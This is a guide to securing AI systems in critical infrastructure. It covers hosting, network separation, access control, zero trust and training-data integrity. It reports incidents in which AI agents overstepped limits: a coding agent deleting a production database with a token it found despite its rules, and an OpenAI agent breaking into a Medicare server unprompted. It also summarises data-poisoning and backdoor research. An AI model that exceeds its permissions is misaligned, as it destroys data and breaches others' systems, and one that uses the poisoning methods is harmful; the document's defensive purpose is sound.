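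Whether an on-site server or the cloud is cheaper depends on how long the model runs. If an on-site server costs $25,000 a year, including upkeep, and a similar cloud machine costs $5 an hour, the cloud is cheaper below 5,000 hours a year. A forecaster that runs for one hour a day would cost $1,825 a year in the cloud, and a fault predictor that runs all the time would cost $43,800.

Confidentiality can decide where a model is hosted, regardless of price. CISA and its partners advise against sharing sensitive data with externally hosted models, especially network diagrams, equipment inventories and safety documents, which stay useful to an attacker for years. They also point out that a foreign provider may have to obey its own government's orders. They want any cloud contract to state who is responsible for data protection, access control, incident response and audits.

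### Which connections it gets

To avoid needless connections like those Greig described at the attacked water systems, an operator can require a written business case for every connection. In January 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies published *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which lists what the business case should cover: the purpose and benefit of the connection, the risk the organisation will accept, the damage a compromise could do, any new dependence on outside services, and the senior person who owns the risk. The agencies present these principles as goals, not minimum requirements.

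For AI, CISA and its partners prefer designs that push data out of the control network. The historian sends out readings on a schedule, so the model doesn't need a login to the historian. If the model instead logged in to pull the readings, an attacker who took over the model would also gain a standing route into the plant.

Suppose an attacker has nevertheless taken full control of a model's server. Three measures limit what they can reach.

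A one-way link lets readings out of the control network and nothing back in. The strictest version is a data diode, a device whose hardware can carry data in only one direction, so a misconfiguration cannot open a return path. An attacker can still falsify the model's forecasts but cannot use the link to send a command to a controller. The NCSC and its partners caution that a diode guarantees only the direction of the data, so false readings pass through it as easily as true ones. They also advise against adding a second diode in the opposite direction and relying on software to handle incoming data, because that restores the two-way connection.

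A cheaper measure is to allow only connections that start inside the control network. This leaves no entry point open to outside systems, but their replies can still carry harmful content into the network.

A buffer zone, or demilitarised zone (DMZ), is a separate network segment between the control network and everything else. The historian sends its readings one way to a second historian in the zone, and models and office software query only that copy. An attacker who takes over a model or an office program might alter the copy, but would have to cross another boundary to reach the original or the controllers.

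A separate safety system limits the physical damage if an attacker gets past the other defences. For example, a relay could disconnect any transformer whose oil gets hotter than 105 °C. It would need its own sensor, and settings that nobody can change from the network the AI uses. Even if a compromised fault predictor hid a developing fault for weeks, the relay should still disconnect the transformer when it overheats. But a safety system protects only against the dangers it measures, so this relay would not protect against a forecast that is too low or a bad switching plan.

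This separation restricts the flow of data and updates, and the people who maintain the models may object. A model in the buffer zone can still receive readings almost at once, though, because one-way links carry them outwards. Data from outside, such as weather forecasts, can also enter the zone. The NCSC and its partners recommend accepting only data that matches a known good pattern, which for a day's weather might be 24 hourly temperatures between −40 and 45 °C.

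Delaying updates for checks often does little harm. If new heat pumps add 2 MW to the winter peak every month, holding back a retrained forecaster for a week makes the forecast about 0.5 MW too low, on a peak of 2,000 MW. Urgent security fixes can't always wait that long, so they need a faster route, with staff available to check them.

The objection holds for a cloud model that has to adjust voltages every few seconds, because it needs constant two-way communication. The operator would have to run such a model inside the control network or do without it.

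Separation can even improve the supply of data during an attack. The NCSC and its partners point out that a site with data diodes may be able to cut its other outside connections while still sending readings out. The forecaster could then keep working while the operator dealt with the intruder.

### What to demand from suppliers

An operator needs to know what a system contains to decide sensibly where to place it. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of an AI bill of materials, in seven groups. These contents supplement the ordinary list of software components, for which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) gives the basic contents. The main entries for the invented operator's forecaster might be the following.

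| Group | Entries for the forecaster |
|---|---|
| The list itself | Author, version, date and digital signature |
| Whole system | Components, producer, intended use, data flows, and outside services such as the weather feed |
| Models | Producer, version, hash of the weights, training method, known weaknesses, and any earlier model it derives from |
| Datasets | Origin, processing steps, sensitivity and hash of the 26,280 demand records |
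| Infrastructure | Libraries, firmware and hardware |
| Security | Access controls, certifications, and where to look up known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | Results of robustness tests, uptime and response time |

The list is most useful when something goes wrong elsewhere. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular model, the operator can search the list for anything derived from that model. The operator can also check whether two of its systems rely on the same supplier, which would expose them to a common-cause failure.

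None of the entries is mandatory. If whoever compiles the list can't access the model file, they should record its hash as unknown, which warns the operator that it can't verify what it received. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding a system's level of autonomy but left it out. An operator should probably add it to its own lists, because it would help in judging the impact of a compromise. The group also stresses that a list protects nothing unless the operator connects it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

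The contract has to cover what happens after delivery. CISA and its partners recommend negotiating most of the following terms.

- The supplier states where it hosts the models and what other companies' products they depend on.
- The supplier reports any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, even if no attacker is involved. The operator should also ask for notice before the supplier changes a model, and for the right to keep the old version while it tests the new one. Otherwise a hosted model could behave differently one morning under the same name.
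- The contract says whether the supplier may train on the operator's data, where the data stays and how the supplier encrypts it. The operator needs to settle this before sharing anything, because a model may retain traces of its training data after the supplier deletes the files.
- The product can run on site, or at least without a constant internet connection.
- The operator can switch AI features off by itself. It should test this before signing, since some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need the internet, and the equipment has to keep working without it.

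A small water company may have little power to negotiate these terms with a large vendor, but it can still use them to choose between products. A vendor's refusal to say where a model runs is a good reason to consider another vendor.

### Placing the operator's three systems

The invented operator could reasonably settle on the following arrangement. What each employee or program may do within it is a further decision.

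| | Location | Connections | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecaster | Own server in the buffer zone, at the edge of level 3 | Receives readings over a one-way link and weather data from one supplier; sends forecasts to planners | Advises; planners set the schedule |
| Fault predictor | Own server at level 3, in a separate segment | Receives readings from the historian; has no outside connection | Flags transformers for inspection; cannot cancel a routine inspection |
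| Language-model assistant | Own server on the business network, at level 4 | Reads approved copies of manuals; has no access to the internet or the control network | Drafts switching plans; engineers check and approve them |

The forecaster needs data from both sides, and the buffer zone provides it without connecting the internet to the plant. Cloud hosting would also be defensible because the model is small, it runs for an hour a day, and planners have time to notice a failure and estimate demand another way. The operator keeps the model on site mainly because a winter storm could cut the link to the cloud.

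The fault predictor's output is more sensitive, because an attacker could use a list of the transformers closest to failing to choose targets. The model also runs all year and needs nothing from outside, so the cloud would cost more and add little. But with the model on site, a tampered update would put the attacker's software inside the control network. The predictor therefore gets its own network segment, with a firewall that lets it receive readings but blocks it from contacting any controller. Supervisors read its warnings on a local screen and enter the inspections by hand, which is manageable at about one alarm a week.

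The assistant is the hardest case. It reads documents that the operator should not give to an outside host, so it runs on site, even if that means using a less capable model. How much it should be allowed to do is more debatable. The order in which staff open and close switches affects safety, so an engineer must review each plan the assistant drafts, not just sign it. The operator also has a second program check each draft against fixed rules, and crews test every line for voltage before they touch it. If engineers still approve nearly every draft within a minute or two, the operator should limit the assistant to finding the right page in the manual and have engineers write the plans themselves.

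## Controlling who and what can change the system

The invented operator has decided where its three AI systems run and which networks they can reach. Some people must still be able to retrain the forecaster, correct a faulty reading and install a new version of the assistant. An intruder who takes over one of their accounts gets the same powers. The operator therefore has to decide how people and programs prove their identity and what each may do.

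### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication checks that a person or program is who or what it claims to be, and authorisation determines what it may then do. Either can fail while the other works. For example, someone who logs in with a planner's stolen password has defeated authentication. If the real planner can delete three years of demand records because nobody changed a default setting, the failure is in authorisation.

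People can prove their identity with something they know (a password), something they have (a hardware key) or a physical trait such as a fingerprint. Multifactor authentication (MFA) requires at least two of these, so a thief who has only the password can't log in.

Services, the programs that run in the background without a user, can't press the button on a hardware key. The program that adds new readings to the demand records instead identifies itself with a secret stored on its server, often a token. Most tokens are strings of characters that work for anyone who has a copy, so someone who finds one in a forgotten file can use it to pose as the service.

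An AI agent is also a program, but its permissions are harder to choose. The data-collection program makes the same few requests every hour, so an engineer can list them in advance and block everything else. An agent decides its next request as it works, so its permissions have to be safe for anything it might try, including requests nobody anticipated.

### Limiting what one account can do

Under least privilege, the forecaster's account can read demand records and weather data and write forecasts, but it can't edit the records or replace the model's weights. A separate account writes new weights, and it works only while staff are retraining the model. An attacker who takes over the forecaster can falsify forecasts until somebody notices, but can't poison the next version of the model.

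Separation of duties means no single person or account can complete a sensitive action. Suppose 12 employees can each edit old demand records, and an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over any one account in a year. The chance of taking over at least one is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. Now suppose one of eight planners must propose each edit and one of four data managers must approve it. The attacker then needs an account from each group, and the chance falls to (1 − 0.98⁸) × (1 − 0.98⁴), or about 1.2%.

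That figure assumes that each account is compromised independently of the others. An attacker who gets into one computer often uses it to reach the next, so the real chance would be higher. The rule also depends on approvers reading what they approve, which people often fail to do after the first few dozen requests.

Operators can also issue credentials that expire quickly. A thief who finds a one-year token at a random moment can use it for another six months on average. If tokens last 15 minutes, a copy in an old file or email is almost certainly useless. Short lifetimes help much less against an intruder who controls the server, because the server keeps receiving new tokens.

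### How a coding agent deleted a production database

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car-rental companies, so its incident is only an analogy for critical infrastructure. It is still one of the clearest examples of how one carelessly granted permission can let an agent cause a disaster.

On 24 April 2026, PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with a single request. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the database that PocketOS's customers were relying on.

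Railway's report, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the main point. The token was long-lived and valid for everything in PocketOS's account, the widest access Railway offers. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains. The deletion was possible because the token also had authority over production storage, which it did not need for that job.

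Crane wrote that Railway had no way to restrict a token and gave no warning of what this one could do. Abdelwahab replied that tokens limited to a single workspace or project existed, but conceded that the process didn't make it obvious which one to choose. Railway's token scopes, as Abdelwahab lists them, limit where a token works, down to a single environment, but not which actions it can perform there. Even a narrower token, created to manage the live system's domains, might therefore have been able to delete that system's data.

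Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane believed they had disappeared with the volume, and he restored a three-month-old copy. His customers spent a Saturday handing over cars without records of recent bookings. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also held off-site copies. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both sides later said the data had been recovered.

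Railway's website held deletions for 48 hours in case the user changed their mind, but deletion requests sent by software took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to those requests. This seems a better safeguard than a confirmation question, which an agent could answer itself.

### Why limits belong outside the model

According to Crane, both Cursor's own instructions and the project's rules forbade the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When he asked the agent to explain the deletion, it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is more generated text and poor evidence of what caused the behaviour. The deletion itself is better evidence that written rules don't reliably stop an agent, and Crane describes system prompts as "advisory, not enforcing".

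A rule in a prompt is worth including because it makes a forbidden action less likely. But the model processes the rule as text alongside all its other input, so an attacker's prompt injection may override it. A separate program that blocks forbidden requests will do so regardless of the model's input.

At the invented operator, this program is a gateway between the assistant and everything else. It works as follows.

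1. An engineer logs in with MFA and asks the assistant to plan the work for taking a line out of service.
2. The assistant asks the gateway for the manual it needs.
3. The gateway checks that the assistant may read manuals, and that this engineer may read this one.
4. If both checks pass, the gateway fetches the manual with a short-lived credential of its own and passes on the text. The assistant never sees the credential.
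5. The gateway records the assistant's identity and version, the engineer's name, the request and the result.

The second check in step 3 prevents the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its wide permissions on behalf of someone with narrower ones. Without this check, a trainee who isn't allowed to open the network diagrams could learn what they contain by asking the assistant to summarise them.

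The record in step 5 is useful only if the assistant has its own identity. If it worked under the engineer's account, the log would show the engineer doing everything, and investigators couldn't tell the engineer's mistakes from the assistant's. The operator also couldn't block the assistant without locking out the engineer. Railway's system had this problem. Abdelwahab explains that it handled the agent's request as it would have handled one from a person's command line or an automated script. The log also needs the engineer's name, because otherwise staff could blame the assistant for actions they had asked for.

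Railway also offers a connection designed for agents, with short-lived tokens, no token stored on the user's disk and a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse the tools it has, for example by deleting the wrong thing if one of them allows deletion. Abdelwahab's claim that the connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

### An intruder without an account

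Of the three incidents, only the Medicare breach involved an essential service. The breached system publishes statistics about Australia's public health insurance, and none of the reports suggests that the breach disrupted payments or treatment. In this case the AI agent was the intruder, and it didn't attack another AI system.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government institute, it broke into the Medicare statistics portal.

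OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface, without an account or password. The model read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or credentials, or deleted anything. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the prime minister also said the model was not believed to have accessed personal information.

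Nobody had given the agent permission to do this, but it used the server's permissions. A program that answers questions from the public needs little access beyond reading the statistics it publishes. This one could evidently also read settings and create files. Stricter limits on the server would have left the agent with less to find, though they wouldn't have removed the flaw that let it in.

OpenAI controlled a second permission, the agent's access to other people's servers. An agent that looks up published figures needs to read web pages, but this one could send any request. If its requests had passed through a gateway like the invented operator's, with a list of approved sites and request types, the gateway might have blocked the attack.

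OpenAI noticed the breach only in a later review of billions of agent runs, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency's staff found the email a day later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The delay is a reason for operators to limit what anonymous visitors can make a server do, since a breach may go unreported for a long time.

### A hijacked AI tool at Binance

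Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $6.3 billion in October 2026. The case is another analogy, but still a useful one, because the attackers moved from one employee's computer to the next, much as an intruder might move through a utility.

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, posted within hours of the theft, said that an attacker had apparently used an engineer's compromised laptop to reach an internal service and submit withdrawals. The company had found no sign that the wallets' secret keys had leaked. The attacker seems not to have needed them, since the company's own systems accepted the requests. The same could happen with the key an operator uses to sign model files. Keeping the key secret doesn't help if an intruder can make the signing system sign whatever they like.

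A fuller account followed on 3 November. According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026; the sum is in Singapore dollars), the attack began in June, when an employee on the wallet team downloaded a tampered tool. Binance replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the team. In September another engineer, who was looking for a new job, downloaded malicious code after a sham interview. On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they started the theft from the second developer's computer, using credentials stolen from the first.

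Binance's account, as AsiaOne reports it, does not describe the AI tool's permissions, but they helped someone at one engineer's computer gain control of two colleagues' systems. This looks like a confused deputy problem, although a flaw in the tool could have had the same result. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026) reports that one of Binance's chief executives said the company had loosened some staff permissions during the year's AI push and would now tighten them. The article does not link the loosened permissions to the theft.

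The second permission that mattered was the developers' authority over the wallets. Requiring two developers to approve each withdrawal might not have helped, because the attackers controlled two developers' systems. The 1.2% calculated above has this weakness. An approver is a stronger safeguard if they work in a different team and approve on a separate device that the AI tool can't reach.

### Zero trust in operational technology

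Networks used to let anyone who got past the perimeter move around freely. Zero trust instead checks every request, wherever it comes from, based on who is making it and in what circumstances. It also assumes that an intruder is already inside. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published on 29 April with the FBI and three US government departments, explains how far this approach can work in industrial plants.

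The guidance calls it "neither reasonable nor feasible" to apply the office version everywhere. Plants run continuously, a badly timed security check can stop a physical process, and much of the equipment is decades old. The table lists the main things that old equipment can't support and the substitutes that CISA and its partners suggest.

| Usual control | Problem with old equipment | Substitute |
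|---|---|---|
| A personal login with MFA | Many devices predate modern login systems, and operators share one account | MFA at the entrance to the network, locked rooms, and a vault that stores and changes the shared password |
| Authenticated and encrypted messages | Older protocols often have neither | Encrypted tunnels that start and end outside the devices |
| Scanning for weaknesses | A scan can knock a device offline | Listening to network traffic without sending anything |
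| Security software on the device | Too little computing power, or the warranty forbids it | Watching for unexpected processes, settings or memory use |
| Detailed logs | Devices record very little | Recording whole sessions at the entrance, and keeping process data |
| Prompt security updates | Updating may mean stopping the plant | Isolating the device until planned maintenance |

For remote access, this entrance is a jump host, a heavily protected computer in the buffer zone. Engineers and vendors log in to it first, then connect to the equipment from there. The jump host can identify each person and record what they did, even if the equipment is a 20-year-old controller that can't distinguish between users. CISA and its partners strongly recommend jump hosts for adding user authentication to old networks.

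A jump host protects only the connections that pass through it, so it would not have protected any undocumented modems at the attacked water utilities. The guidance therefore calls for operators to list their equipment and connections before designing anything, and a small water company could reasonably spend its first month on that.

The guidance's strongest recommendation is to keep the plant's login system separate from the office's. Many companies manage staff accounts with Microsoft's Active Directory. Intruders in an office network can steal credentials from it, as the group known as Volt Typhoon has done, and if the plant accepts the same credentials, they can log in there too. Engineers at the invented operator therefore have two accounts. The fault predictor uses the plant's login system and the assistant uses the office's, so an attacker who takes over every office account still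 can't change the predictor. Having two accounts is less convenient for engineers, and the operator has one more list to update when an employee leaves.

Just-in-time access gives people special permissions only for as long as a job takes. Suppose the fault predictor's vendor needs to log in four times a year, for two hours each time. A just-in-time account would be open for 8 hours a year, compared with 8,760 for a permanent one. An attacker with the vendor's password would therefore find the just-in-time account closed 99.9% of the time. The guidance warns that the permission has to arrive promptly. Otherwise staff will find unofficial ways to connect, which nobody will be monitoring.

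CISA and its partners prefer digital signatures to encryption for much of a plant's network traffic, because integrity usually matters more there than confidentiality. Signatures also fail more safely, because an expired certificate need not halt the plant if the messages are still readable.

### RAND's security levels for model weights

The zero trust guidance covers plants in general. For model weights, people often cite a scale from the research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker a system could probably withstand.

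| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A top state's highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

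The scale makes it easier to discuss how much protection is enough. An operator worried about criminals and disgruntled staff can aim for something like level 3, while one that expects to be targeted by a foreign state will need a higher level. But the RAND researchers designed the levels to prevent theft of the most advanced models' weights, not tampering, so reaching a high level doesn't guarantee that the weights are safe from alteration.

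Some measures, such as reducing the number of people who can reach the weights, help against both theft and tampering. Others, such as limiting how fast data leaves the server, work only against theft. At 1 megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a 1-terabyte model. But a limit on outgoing data does not stop an attacker from altering the model, which may require changing only a few numbers.

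Advice on preventing theft can conflict with an operator's needs. Keeping very few copies of the weights reduces the risk of theft, but makes it easier for an attacker or a fire to destroy them all. The hypothetical operator's forecasting model is small, and a thief could train a similar one from public data. Losing the only good copy, or running an altered one, would be worse than having it stolen, so the operator keeps protected backups and accepts a slightly higher risk of theft.

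### What the operator's assistant may do

The gateway needs a definite rule for each kind of request. These are the operator's rules for the language-model assistant.

| Action | Rule | How the operator enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Read manuals | Allowed | The gateway opens approved copies and cannot edit them |
| Read live data | Allowed with a second person's approval | A control-room engineer releases a snapshot from the copy in the buffer zone |
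| Draft a plan | Allowed | The gateway saves drafts in a folder that no control system reads |
| Issue a command | Forbidden | The assistant has no account on the control system and no network route to it |
| Alter logs | Forbidden | Logs go to a separate server that accepts new entries but no changes |
| Delete backups | Forbidden | The backup system has no account for the assistant |

Live data is the most debatable entry. The assistant drafts better plans when it has data on which breakers are open, and reading that data does not affect the grid. But current grid data is also useful to an attacker, and a permanent connection would give anyone who took over the assistant a constant view of it. With a snapshot, the engineer who asked for the plan and the colleague who releases the data both know what the assistant has received. The snapshot is timestamped because a plan based on two-hour-old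 breaker positions could be dangerous.

Having an engineer enter each approved plan by hand takes a few more minutes, but it means the assistant needs no connection to the breakers. Some engineers might prefer to let the assistant issue commands once a person approves them. That would require a working connection, with the approval step as its only barrier. A command could then reach the breakers if an attacker bypassed that step or a tired engineer approved the command without checking it.

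The rules themselves also need protection. If one administrator can change the gateway's list alone, an attacker gains more by stealing that administrator's password than by compromising the assistant. CISA and its partners want changes to access rules to go through the same formal review as changes to plant equipment, including a safety review. The operator requires one person from the security team and one from the control room to approve each change, and gives the assistant no way to edit the list or request a change to it.

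### Fast access in an emergency

Strict controls on changes can prolong a power cut. Suppose a storm has cut off an area that uses 200 MW, and an engineer could restore power by changing a controller's settings, but a second person must approve the change. If that person takes ten minutes to answer the phone, customers go without 200 × 1/6, or about 33 MWh. If each MWh not supplied costs customers $10,000, the delay costs them about $330,000. People could also die if the area includes a hospital with a faulty generator.

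The zero trust guidance calls emergency access "non-negotiable". It recommends written procedures and, where necessary, short-lived, strictly audited emergency accounts, which engineers call break-glass accounts. It leaves the details to operators, and the invented operator has chosen the following.

- The passwords are on paper, in sealed envelopes in the control room's safe. They work without the central login system, since its failure may be the emergency. No AI agent can find them by searching a disk, as the PocketOS agent did.
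- Each account opens one part of the system, such as the controllers in one region.
- Nobody has to approve its use, but logging in immediately alerts the shift supervisor and the security team.
- The access ends after four hours, and staff change the password after every use.

On old controllers that can't end a session by themselves, the jump host or a supervisor has to do it.

The next working day, an auditor who wasn't on the shift compares the engineer's written reason with the recording of the session and the settings that changed. If the engineer reported restoring one line but also changed the alarm limits on a transformer, the auditor asks why. The recordings are on a server outside the control network, where the person using the account can't edit them. If the storm has cut the connection to that server too, the engineer keeps a paper log, and the auditor relies more on comparing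 the controllers' settings with the last approved copy.

Once a month the auditor also counts the sealed envelopes that hold the emergency account passwords. A login without a broken seal suggests that somebody has copied a password. The auditor should also find out why a seal was broken if nobody logged in. If staff used the accounts 20 times in a year, ordinary access is probably too slow, and the operator should speed it up before people start using the emergency accounts routinely.

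An audit after the fact can't prevent abuse. An attacker who gets into the safe, or an insider who invents an emergency, has up to four hours of control over part of the grid. The operator accepts this risk because an engineer might otherwise be locked out during a blackout. Nobody needs to delete a backup or a log in a hurry, so no emergency account can do so, and even ordinary deletions take effect only after a delay, much like Railway's 48 hours.

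Revoking permissions may be as urgent as granting them. The Binance attackers kept moving money for nearly four hours, and AsiaOne reports that the company had to build new procedures to revoke their authorisations during the theft. The invented operator can cut off its assistant with one switch at the gateway, which also cancels every token issued on the assistant's behalf. Any shift supervisor may use the switch without asking, because a false alarm does little harm. Engineers write switching plans from the manuals until someone turns the assistant back on. Supervisors practise using the switch twice a year.

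## Keeping training data intact

The access rules still let a small group of people and programs change the hypothetical operator's demand records. Those people could make mistakes, act dishonestly or lose control of their accounts, and the programs could malfunction or be compromised. False data can also come from a supplier's weather file or a faulty meter. The operator therefore also has to check the data before it enters a model.

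*AI Data Security*, which the NSA and five partner agencies wrote partly for operators of critical infrastructure, recommends ten practices:

1. Use reliable sources and track where data comes from.
2. Use hashes to check data in storage and in transit.
3. Sign the original data and every revision.
4. Process data on trusted infrastructure.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and control access to it.
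6. Encrypt it.
7. Store it on devices that meet government standards.
8. Protect privacy, for example by masking personal details.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Keep reassessing the risks.

Encryption, masking and secure erasure mainly keep data secret. Against poisoning, the operator relies mostly on known sources, hashes, signatures and access control.

### From the meter to the training run

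Data provenance is the record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. The operator documents the provenance of the demand records in five steps.

| Step | Check | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Accept readings only from listed meters and suppliers, and log which one sent each reading | Data from an unknown device |
| Collection | Hash each hour's readings as they arrive | Any later change to the raw readings |
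| Revision | Keep the original, and have whoever corrects it sign the new version | Who changed what, and any unsigned edit |
| Storage | Add every reading and revision to an append-only record | Deleted or rewritten history |
| Training | Recompute the hashes and check the signatures before loading anything | Any change since the earlier steps |

The operator has to hash new readings early, since hashing them only at each monthly retraining would give an intruder up to a month to alter them unnoticed. It also hashes the raw readings before converting units or filling gaps, because even a harmless change produces a different hash.

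Training data sometimes has to be revised. If a meter sticks at zero for two hours, for example, a data manager has to replace the zeros with estimates. The NSA and its partners recommend storing lasting changes like this as new entries, with a note of what changed. If the manager's account later turns out to have been compromised, staff can find everything signed with it and go back to the original data.

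An append-only record accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. One way to enforce this is to put the hash of each entry into the next one. If an intruder lowers a reading from last January, the hash of that entry no longer matches the copy in the following entry. The intruder could hide this by recomputing every later entry, but that would change the newest hash too. The operator therefore copies the newest hash every night to a server that a different team runs.

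If the database fails its check before training, the guidance says to abort and audit the whole database. Aborting does little harm because the forecaster can run on its old weights for a week with almost no loss of accuracy. The check has to cover the exact copy that the training program loads. Otherwise, an intruder could swap the file between the check and the training run.

A hash or signature still shows only that nobody has changed the data since the operator collected it, not that the data was true at the time. A badly calibrated meter, or one that an attacker has tampered with, produces false readings that pass every check in the table.

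To check whether readings are true, the operator has to compare them with independent data. The power delivered by stations and imports should equal what customers use plus losses in the wires. Suppose the records show demand of 1,600 MW for an hour in which 1,860 MW entered the grid. The difference is 260 MW, but losses are normally about 60 MW. To hide this discrepancy, an intruder would also have to falsify the generation records, which another department keeps for billing. The operator has to check live measurements for falsification in the same way, but has less time to do it.

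### Poor accuracy and hidden triggers

Some poisoning attacks make a model less accurate overall. The simplest method is label flipping, in which an attacker changes the correct answers attached to training examples. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested this on images of handwritten digits. Flipping 20% of the labels reduced the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple statistical model, by about 7 percentage points. It reduced the accuracy of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, by less than one point.

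An attacker who wants this effect may therefore have to falsify a lot of data, and the result shows up in ordinary tests. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call such attacks sabotage and consider them relatively easy to detect by monitoring performance.

A backdoor is harder to notice. Suppose an attacker adds false records to the forecaster's training data, each showing three successive temperature readings of exactly 7.77 °C before an evening of very low demand. The model may learn to predict low demand whenever it sees those readings. Real weather almost never produces that pattern, so the forecaster passes its tests. The attacker can later insert the three readings into the live weather data on a day when a low forecast would do damage.

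### Poisoning data from the web

The operator collects its own demand records, but its language-model assistant is built on a model that someone else trained on text from the web. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker could get false data into such a training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how, and the 2025 guidance draws on its findings.

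Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on domains whose owners have stopped paying for them. In an attack called split-view poisoning, someone can buy such a domain and put a different image at the old address, so that later users download something the collection's creators never saw.

At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of a collection of about 400 million images, or roughly 40,000 images, for $60 a year. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled several tenths of a percent of some older, smaller collections. When researchers simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy, the resulting model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time.

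Wikipedia is open to a different attack, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. Many developers train models on the copies of its articles that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but pages are copied in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied. The false text then stays in the published copy even after a volunteer corrects the live page. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned up to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. They made no edits to test this, and the estimate does not account for blocked accounts or limits on how fast one person can edit.

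The researchers also looked for signs that somebody had already bought domains to poison two of the collections, and found none. After their warning, the maintainers of six collections published hashes of the images so that downloaders could reject any that had changed. However, of the 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard all the others still online, though most had probably just been resized or compressed again. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying pages in random order or holding each copy back until moderators had reviewed recent edits.

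Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from. Users could then use that text to get around the model's safeguards.

### How few documents a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether a few false documents can harm a language model that learns from a very large amount of text. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities ran the experiment, the largest of its kind at the time. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text, as in normal development.

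The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each contained an ordinary passage, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared, and to produce gibberish after it.

The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and their share of the training text made little difference. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the models with 13 billion weights, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

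This complicates the guidance's suggestion to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison. Souly and colleagues also poisoned an existing model during fine-tuning, a shorter round of extra training, and found that raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely weakened the attack. In another experiment, further training on clean data alone did slowly weaken a backdoor, so clean data may help more when it comes after the poison.

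The backdoor in the study produced gibberish, which is much less dangerous than a plausible wrong instruction. The researchers did not test whether complex behaviour needs more documents, or whether a backdoor planted at the start survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

A follow-up a year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), found that a backdoor planted in the initial training text can survive later training on clean data. Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of that text, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When triggered, the backdoor made an agent issue a command of the attacker's choosing. The largest agent, with 4 billion weights, did so at least once in 32 attempts for about 92% of the test requests when the trigger was an innocent-looking file path, but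 for only about 10% when it was a rare string of symbols. Larger models were more vulnerable, and tests without the trigger showed no sign of a problem.

The main experiment used about 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) of poisoned text, roughly 240 times as much as the 250 documents contained, so these results don't show that 250 documents are enough to hijack an agent. The attack still worked some of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is much closer to the amount in those documents.

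The operator can't inspect the text its assistant was originally trained on. The NSA and its partners suggest asking the developer to certify that the training data contained nothing known to be compromised, but a certificate can't rule out poisoned data that nobody has found. Testing the finished model for backdoors may help. The strict permissions matter more, since an assistant that can only read manuals and draft plans can't run an attacker's command.

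### Experiments on infrastructure models

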